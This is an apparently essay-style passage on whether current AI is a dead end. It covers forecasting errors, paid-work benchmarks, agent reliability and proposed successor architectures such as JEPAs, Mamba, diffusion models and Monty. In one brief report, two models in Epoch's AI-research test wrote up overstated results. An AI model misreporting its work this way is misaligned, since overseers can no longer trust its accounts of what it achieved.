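Most other forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting other events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

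Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94% by September.

These results are strong evidence against the prediction that progress would soon slow down. They are weaker evidence against Boiten's argument, because test scores and revenue can rise quickly while systems remain undependable. The underestimates also may not continue. Forecasters who learn that they were too cautious may overcorrect, and they will then expect too much if the method reaches a real limit.

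### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) comes closer than most benchmarks to measuring useful work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

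An increase from one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that these systems only sound competent. Still, the index measures capability. A client who ordered ten projects from Fable could expect about four to be good enough, and would have to inspect all ten to find them.

Models looked much less impressive when the research group Epoch AI tried them on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), its staff graded six recent models by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Fable 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

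A model can average 82% without any complete successes if tasks have many requirements. If a report has an 82% chance of meeting each of ten requirements, and failures are independent, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. The kind of work probably matters too, because freelance clients usually describe what they want, whereas researchers have to decide what is worth reporting. Epoch found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which limits how much they can improve by checking themselves.

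### Inventing a new method

If current AI systems could invent their own replacement, they would be useful for reaching AGI even if their design could never get there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a stronger version of the dead-end argument, that current architectures may lack even the ability to invent better ones. *From AGI to ASI* lists a possible cause, an "abstraction barrier" that might leave a model trained on human concepts unable to form new ones from raw data.

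In a small test of this ability, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are poor evidence of an ability to invent one.

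The failure fits the abstraction barrier, but it could also have a simpler explanation. Researchers publish methods that worked, and most ideas for new training methods don't work, so a typical human attempt might also fall far short of the target. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same starting point and budget. Still, the test is evidence against the claim that models could already take over this kind of research by themselves.

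### Why a rising curve is not enough

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* separates the question of whether the current trend will continue from the question of whether it leads to the intended goal. A rising curve does not settle either one.

Many processes follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off at some ceiling C:

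score = C / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here t is time, r sets how fast the score rises, and t₀ is when the score reaches half of the ceiling C. A curve with a ceiling of 50% fits the two Remote Labor Index scores exactly as well as one with a ceiling of 100%.

| Date | Score if the ceiling is 50% | Score if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 41.3% |
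| May 2027 | 49% | 76% |

The curves are only illustrations, and new results may show which is closer to the actual trend. But passing a score only rules out ceilings below it. The November result refutes the prediction that agents would stay under 10%, though not the prediction that they will stop at 60%.

Even a score of 100% on the index would show only that agents can complete the kinds of freelance projects it includes, not that they can run a company or that an airline could leave them unsupervised. A result refutes a dead-end claim only if the claim rules that result out.

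### Whether agents have become more reliable

Boiten's 2024 forecast of "no foundational increase in reliability" is fairly specific and can be checked. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models, ten of which came out after his article, so their results are a reasonable first check.

The separate measures behind the small overall gain moved very differently. Rabanser and colleagues found clear gains in calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They found little progress in discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A refund agent that gets 80% of requests right and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which refunds to check. On the general assistant tasks, discrimination got worse in some of the newest models.

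Consistency also improved very little. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. Results varied even though the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model's settings allowed it. Many models also remained sensitive to wording. For example, "end my plan" might fail even when "cancel my subscription" worked. Most of them handled broken tools better than rephrased requests.

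Safety, by contrast, improved noticeably. In the customer-service tasks, which simulate an airline, newer models broke the rules much less often. Their most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise warns that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. If an airline's agent makes 999 errors of $10 each and one of $100,000, the largest error accounts for 91% of the money lost, but a random sample of 100 errors would miss it nine times out of ten.

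Boiten's forecast therefore holds up fairly well for consistency, but badly for calibration and safety. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately trained for the qualities that improved. If so, some kinds of reliability improve when developers work on them, and progress in the others may be slow partly because developers have chosen to work on other things.

The consistency score, (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, also has a mathematical quirk that makes slow progress less surprising. Since an average of squares is never less than the square of the average,

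average consistency ≥ (2A − 1)²

where A is the average accuracy. For an accuracy of 16.7%, the lowest in the Princeton results, the minimum is 0.44. It falls to zero at 50% and is only 0.36 at 80%, the highest accuracy in the results. A model that nearly always fails is consistent, and as models improve from there, they pass through a range where they can be very erratic. Nothing about the accuracy gains so far forced consistency to rise. At 99% accuracy the minimum would be 0.96, so an agent that became accurate enough would have to be consistent too. The hard part is getting to 99% on tasks that matter, and doing so without knowing in advance which requests will cause trouble.

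The evidence is also thin, covering only two benchmarks with a single harness for each. The Princeton team kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in the other 24. Removing the faulty tasks made models look much better calibrated, because a model that is sure of a right answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that rankings of agents change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. An agent that appears better in general may only be better suited to the tasks in one test.

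### Moving targets

If a critic claims that current systems lack some property and names a test for it in advance, a pass is evidence against the claim. Suppose a reader thinks current systems are equally likely to have the property or lack it, and that systems with it would pass the test 80% of the time and systems without it 20% of the time. One pass changes the odds that the property is missing from even to 1 to 4. Passes on three independent tests with the same pass rates change them to 1 to 64.

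Each time a system passes a test, a critic may reply that the test did not really measure the property. But then earlier failures on the same test are not evidence for the critic's claim either, though critics often still cite them. For example, someone who cited language models' poor puzzle scores in 2024 as proof that they could not reason cannot consistently dismiss the high scores of 2026 as irrelevant to reasoning.

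It is reasonable to change a test that has a fault anyone could have pointed out regardless of the result, such as leaked solutions or a wrong answer key. It is also reasonable to state beforehand the limits of what passing a test would show, as the ARC tests' creators did.

Optimists can avoid being wrong in the same way. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said AGI "could come as early as 2026". The word "could" makes this almost impossible to refute. By contrast, the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, grades its own predictions. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it judged two of its last ten right, five partly right and three wrong, and it counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them came true.

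The last of its new predictions, however, is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Lee contrasts this with a panel of experts and superforecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. For the panel, AGI means a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median forecast was 2050. Without a definition for the first prediction, nobody can tell whether the two forecasts are about the same thing, so both could turn out to be right.

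## What the proposed replacements reuse

Several groups are building systems they hope will replace today's language models. Their technical papers show how much of current AI these systems reuse at each of the five layers, from the hardware to the trained weights.

### LeCun's JEPAs and Sutton's OaK

LeCun's JEPAs predict abstract vectors instead of tokens or pixels, but the networks that do this are mostly transformers. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on more than a million hours of internet video, cut into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and two frames that the network handles as tokens. They improved it much as developers improve language models, using more data, a larger network, longer training and higher-resolution video. Together these changes raised its average accuracy on six recognition tests by 4 points, to 88.2%.

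Some JEPAs start from random weights, including the small robot planner in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026). Others start from language models. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a system that answers questions about pictures and video. Its predictor began as the last eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The predictor in *JEPA-WAM* (2026), a robot controller, began as a small Qwen language model.

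The newest results are much better than LeWorldModel's. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a JEPA that also learns to propose actions, so the planner no longer has to start from random ones. Its success rate was 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, up from 28.6% for earlier JEPAs, and 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9%.

Sutton's OaK would reuse less. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, an OaK agent starts with no specific knowledge, so it would not use internet text or model weights trained on it. Sutton told Patel that a language model cannot even serve as a starting point, because its framework does not define knowledge. He may want to change the hardware too. In a July interview written up in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he complained that ordinary computers waste energy moving data between memory and processor, and he proposed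 a more brain-like design in which the data stay in place.

OaK keeps neural networks. In the NeurIPS abstract *The Oak Architecture*, each learned weight has its own step size, and Sutton's continual backpropagation still relies on gradient descent. Little else about the design is available to inspect. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a technical paper behind the idea, tested parts of it in a grid world of four rooms and mentioned "Oak" as a possible extension. According to the blogger galtay, Sutton's notes on the design's eight steps range from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal".

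### State-space models

A state-space model replaces attention with a running memory. In the simplest version, the memory is one number h, and each new input x updates it:

new h = a × old h + b × x

If a is 0.9, an input keeps 35% of its influence after ten steps and almost none after 100. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, computes a and b from the input itself, so the network can learn to keep a name for thousands of tokens and to clear its memory when the subject changes. Mamba returns to the recurrent networks that transformers displaced, but makes the update linear in h. This lets a computer combine many steps at once during training, much as a transformer can combine swaps of cups in pairs.

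The memory stays the same size however long the text is, so long texts take little compute to process. But the fixed size also limits how much the memory can hold. A random token from a vocabulary of 250,000 carries about 18 bits of information, so a memory of a million bits can hold at most about 56,000 of them exactly. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so more of it fits. But a model that has to quote clause 14 of a contract needs to look up specific tokens, which a transformer can do because it keeps a key and a value for every token.

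Developers have mostly settled on models that combine attention layers with alternatives such as Mamba layers. In Nvidia's Nemotron-H models of 2025, Mamba layers replace most of the attention layers. Nvidia reported that these models were at least as accurate as transformers of similar size and up to three times as fast.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model writes all parts of a reply together instead of from left to right. In training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the network predicts the hidden ones from the rest. To write a reply, the network starts with every position hidden, predicts a token for each, keeps the predictions with the highest probability and tries the others again. It might produce 200 tokens in 20 passes, where an ordinary model needs 200 passes.

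Filling several positions at once can produce words that don't belong together. Suppose a two-word gap could hold "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability. The network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each in the second. If the software picks both words independently in the same pass, it gets "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. Using more passes avoids this but gives up some of the speed.

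LLaDA, which Chinese researchers trained from scratch in 2025, has eight billion weights and did about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size on many tests. It is a transformer with attention that runs in both directions. World Labs describes *Atlas* (2026), its world model for text, images, video and 3D scenes, as an autoregressive diffusion transformer. The company trained it "from scratch", but that phrase refers to the weights, not the architecture.

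### Program search guided by networks

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in early 2025 to combine deep learning with program search. A search program tries combinations of basic operations until it finds one that fits the examples, but the number of combinations can be very large. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 50⁶, or about 16 billion, six-step programs. If a neural network narrows the choice to five likely operations at each step, only 5⁶, or 15,625, remain. However, the network may rule out the right answer. If its five suggestions include the correct operation 95% of the time at each step, the search contains the correct program in only 74% of cases.

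Other groups have published the clearest results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps those that score well. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. The ARC system that Frieder describes, in which language models also write the candidate programs, did far better than Case and Danger's search without a neural network. Guidance from language models seems to matter a great deal, although these two systems differ in many other ways.

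### The Thousand Brains Project

The Thousand Brains Project grew out of the company Numenta and the neuroscience theories of its co-founder Jeff Hawkins. Its system, Monty, does not use backpropagation and is built from learning modules loosely modelled on columns in the brain's cortex. Each module receives what a sensor detects at one small spot, together with the sensor's position. To learn a mug, the module stores the features it finds, such as a curved edge or a handle, as points on a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object, it compares each new reading with its stored maps as the sensor moves, and rules out the objects and orientations that no longer fit. Several modules can vote on the object and its orientation to recognise it faster.

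Monty learns by adding points to a map, so a new object does not overwrite an old one, and a few views are enough to learn an object. In 2025 the project reported on Monty's recognition of 77 household objects and their orientations in simulation. The method does address catastrophic forgetting, but recognizing objects is far simpler than writing software or proving theorems, and nobody has shown that the method extends to language.

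### The layers compared

| Alternative | Hardware and software | Gradient-trained networks | Transformer | Objective and data | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA systems | Kept | Kept | Usually kept | New objective, mostly video and images | Sometimes kept |
| OaK | Kept for now | Kept, with changes | Not specified | Dropped | Dropped |
| State-space models | Kept | Kept | Partly or wholly replaced | Kept | Can be converted |
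| Diffusion language models | Kept | Kept | Kept | New objective, same data | Can be converted |
| Guided program search | Kept | Kept as a guide | Often kept | Varies | Often kept |
| Thousand Brains | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

Of the proposed replacements, only the Thousand Brains Project starts over instead of repurposing existing tools, because it uses no gradient-trained networks. Guided program search relies on these networks more than it appears to. In AlphaEvolve and the ARC systems, the network writes the candidate programs. Its role would be minor if it only ordered candidates that the search would have tried anyway.

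The table shows that most of the people who reject today's language models are still relying on gradient-trained networks. It doesn't refute the strongest form of the dead-end argument, because someone who thinks such networks can never work will expect the first five rows to fail too.

### Converting a trained model

Researchers have also tested reuse directly, by taking a finished model and turning it into something else. Attention and state-space models are more closely related than they look. If a designer leaves out the exponential in the attention formula and the step that makes the shares add up to one, the output at position t is

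Σⱼ (qₜ·kⱼ) vⱼ

and a network can compute this from a running table S, to which each token adds every number in its key multiplied by every number in its value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The query qₜ then reads the answer from Sₜ. This is a state-space model whose memory does not decay, so the weights that produce queries, keys and values in a transformer are a sensible starting point for training such a model.

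Aviv Bick and colleagues used the connection in 2024 to convert Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model. They trained each new layer first to mix information between positions as the old attention layer did, and then to match the old layer's output. Finally, they trained the whole network to match the original model's predictions. The same year, Junxiong Wang and colleagues copied attention weights into Mamba layers. Their converted model kept a quarter of the original's attention layers and did about as well in chat tests.

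Starting a diffusion model from an ordinary language model is simpler, because both can be transformers. The main change is to let each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Dream 7B, from 2025, began with the weights of Qwen2.5 7B. Ant Group later built LLaDA 2.0, which has up to 100 billion weights, in the same way.

Developers can turn a vision-language model into a robot controller by representing movements as tokens. OpenVLA, a 2024 system built on Llama 2, divides each dimension of an arm's movement into 256 intervals and assigns each interval a token, reusing 256 tokens that Llama 2 rarely used. The network then predicts the next movement in the same way it previously predicted the next word.

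| Conversion | What it kept | Further training | A fresh start, for comparison | What it lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 to a state-space model | Most weights outside attention | 3 billion tokens | About 300 billion, for early Mamba models | A little accuracy |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Dream 7B | Nearly all weights | 580 billion tokens | 2.3 trillion, for LLaDA | A little general knowledge, though it gained at Sudoku |
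| Llama 2 7B to OpenVLA | Language and image networks | About 21,500 processor-hours | About 184,000, for Llama 2 alone | Some general language ability |

These savings are real but easy to exaggerate. They exclude the cost of training the original model, and the models trained from scratch used different data, so the comparisons are rough. The developers also chose new designs that resembled the old ones. Nobody has a comparable way to transfer a language model's weights to Monty, which has no weights.

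The robot models' gains are probably the best evidence that old weights contain something useful. Google's RT-2, an earlier controller of this type, succeeded in 62% of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for a predecessor that had not learned from the web. It could move an object to a picture of a celebrity who was never mentioned in its robot data. RT-2 learned from the web new situations in which to use the movements in its robot data, but it learned no new movements, as LeCun would have expected.

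### Dubois's path from tokens to states

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper from June, argues that LeCun's choice between language models and world models is a false one. He defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions and a rule that gives the next state for each state and action. A language model fits the definition:

- the state is the text so far;
- the only action is to add a token;
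- the next state is the old text with that token on the end.

Language models are therefore a restricted kind of world model, and general world models lift the restrictions.

This is correct as a matter of definition, but it proves very little. A typewriter fits the definition just as well, since its state is the page, its actions are the keystrokes and its rule is to add a letter. Dubois acknowledges that a language model's rule is trivial and that all the content lies in the choice of token. The important question is whether the network represents the situation the text describes. The Othello experiments he cites are good evidence that a network can do this, but the taxi models, with their impossible streets, show that it doesn't necessarily do so.

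The more useful part of his paper is a path with four steps, each of which changes what the network has to predict:

1. **Several tokens at once.** Extra output layers predict the next few tokens instead of one. Dubois cites a 15% gain on a programming test and notes that DeepSeek-V3 adopted the method. It needs no new data and hardly any change to the network.
2. **A summary of the future.** An extra output predicts a compressed description of the text to come, such as which words it will contain. This improved mathematics and reasoning in models of three to eight billion weights.
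3. **The next internal state.** The transformer predicts its own next vector. Beckmann and colleagues found a better street map in a taxi model with an objective of this type.
4. **The next state of the world after an action.** This is a JEPA in LeCun's full sense.

Dubois thinks that the first three steps would take fairly few resources, because internet text still supplies the training data, and that each stage is a natural starting point for the next. If so, researchers could move through the stages gradually without starting again.

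His paper does not test that, and two theoretical results make it look less straightforward. Hong (2026) proves in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* that a network can predict tokens well without predicting internal states well, and vice versa. A collapsed network, which produces the same vector for every text, predicts vectors perfectly but can predict tokens only from their overall frequency. Conversely, a network can predict tokens perfectly while a part of its vector that the output layer does not use drifts at random. If the network then runs forward on its own predicted vectors, the squared error in that part can be eight times as large after eight steps as after one.

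*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) explains why a pure JEPA has trouble with text. In "the meeting is on ___", the missing word might be "Monday" or "Friday". As with the blurred pictures, squared error favours a point halfway between the two, which may not represent any day. Training can also lower the loss by erasing the difference between "Monday" and "Friday". When Dinh and Vo trained matching systems on 100,000 images and 100,000 sentences, the image version stayed stable, but the text version collapsed on each of five different text samples.

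The experiment was small, and it hid words or short phrases. Balestriero and LeCun's text JEPA avoided the problem by matching whole descriptions of the same picture. Still, a language model seems to need its token objective alongside any new one. Dubois's intermediate steps generally add to next-token prediction, so this is more a reason not to rush those steps than a reason not to take them.

### Where the path may break

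Dubois places the break at the fourth step. A system that learns the effects of actions needs records of what it observed, what it did and what happened next. He estimates that about 10⁹ such samples exist, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. He also doubts that the transformer suits the task, because it was designed for discrete tokens and the physical world is continuous. He thinks the field may need a new design that fits continuous prediction as well as the transformer fits text.

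The data gap looks narrower in practice. After training on its million hours of ordinary video, V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of robot recordings to learn what an arm's movements do. It could then pick up and place objects with arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. This second stage used the robot's recorded actions, although Dubois describes V-JEPA 2 as treating each change of frame as an implicit action. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains its predictor on robot video without action labels and adds the actions only when it learns a particular job. Apparently, a model can learn most of how things move from video, then use a little labelled data to connect that to a robot's controls. Picking up a cup is a simple action, though, and 62 hours might not be enough for surgery.

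On a computer, there is hardly any shortage of the kind of record Dubois says is scarce, because an agent's harness records the state of the task, the command and the result whenever it runs a command.

His doubts about the transformer are harder to settle. He calls cutting video into blocks a workaround because it turns a continuous input back into tokens. But the blocks are separate only in space and time, and the colours inside them remain ordinary numbers with no fixed vocabulary. The repaired planet model also took plain coordinates as input and still used a transformer. Someone may well invent a better design, but nothing so far shows that progress depends on one.

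### LeCun's objective inside a language model

LeCun has helped to build part of this path. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *LLM-JEPA*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, add his objective to existing language models. They use pairs of texts with the same content, such as a description of a search pattern in English and the pattern in code. The loss becomes

loss = next-token loss + λ × distance(vector predicted from the English, vector of the code)

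where λ sets the weight of the new term. The model still learns to write the code, but it also learns to give the two versions matching internal vectors. Ordinary training doesn't do this by itself. When the researchers tracked the distance without training on it, it hardly moved.

The gain depends heavily on the task. On search patterns, a version of Llama with one billion weights improved from 57.3% to 71.5%. On school mathematics, a small Qwen reasoning model improved only from 44.3% to 45.0%. Huang and colleagues mostly added the term while tuning finished models, the largest of which had eight billion weights, so its effect on a leading model is unknown.

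The extra term also doubles the computation for training, because the network must process the paired texts separately. Leaving the term out of three quarters of the batches cuts the total to 1.25 times the usual amount, and the model still outperforms one trained the ordinary way with the same computation. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) points out that most text does not come in pairs, which is a harder restriction to get around.

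The same three researchers removed that restriction in *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026). They take the model's internal vectors at three positions in one text and penalise any bend in the path between them:

penalty = 1 − cos(angle between the first stretch and the second)

On the search patterns, a model with this penalty matched the usual accuracy with a sixteenth of the training data. The paper presents this as a violation of the scaling laws for language models. Tuning on one artificial data set is limited evidence for such a large claim, since those laws mainly describe pretraining on general text. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) also avoids the need for pairs, by adding the objective to a diffusion language model.

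Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun was still calling language models a dead end in July. He can improve a method and still expect it to fall short. But he and his colleagues added the missing objective with one more term in the loss, so its absence is hard to use as a reason for discarding the network.

### Starting over, with help

Each of the six alternatives reuses some existing technology. Even Monty runs on ordinary computers. A system that reused nothing would need something like Sutton's brain-like hardware and a learning method not based on gradient descent, and none of these groups proposes both.

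Current AI could also contribute to a successor in a way the table leaves out. Suppose a language model designed a system like Monty, wrote its code and ran the experiments, and the finished system contained no neural network. This would be a fresh start by the test of what gradient-trained networks do in the new system, because the language model would have built the system without being part of it.

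The case would still refute part of the strongest dead-end claim, which holds that today's models would be no help in building what comes next. It would not refute the premise No addition, which concerns what the new system contains, not who designed it. An investor might not care about that difference, because if models did most of the work of finding their replacement, the money spent on them would have helped produce it. Epoch's test suggests that models could not yet do that work alone in October 2026, though they might still help a person do it.

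Training data make the line between reuse and replacement less clear. Other models generated most of the text on which the K2 Team trained its largest model. If a successor with a completely new design were trained on similar text, it would contain none of the old models' weights but much of what they had learned. That would count as reuse because training data are one of the five layers, even if the old models were no longer in use.
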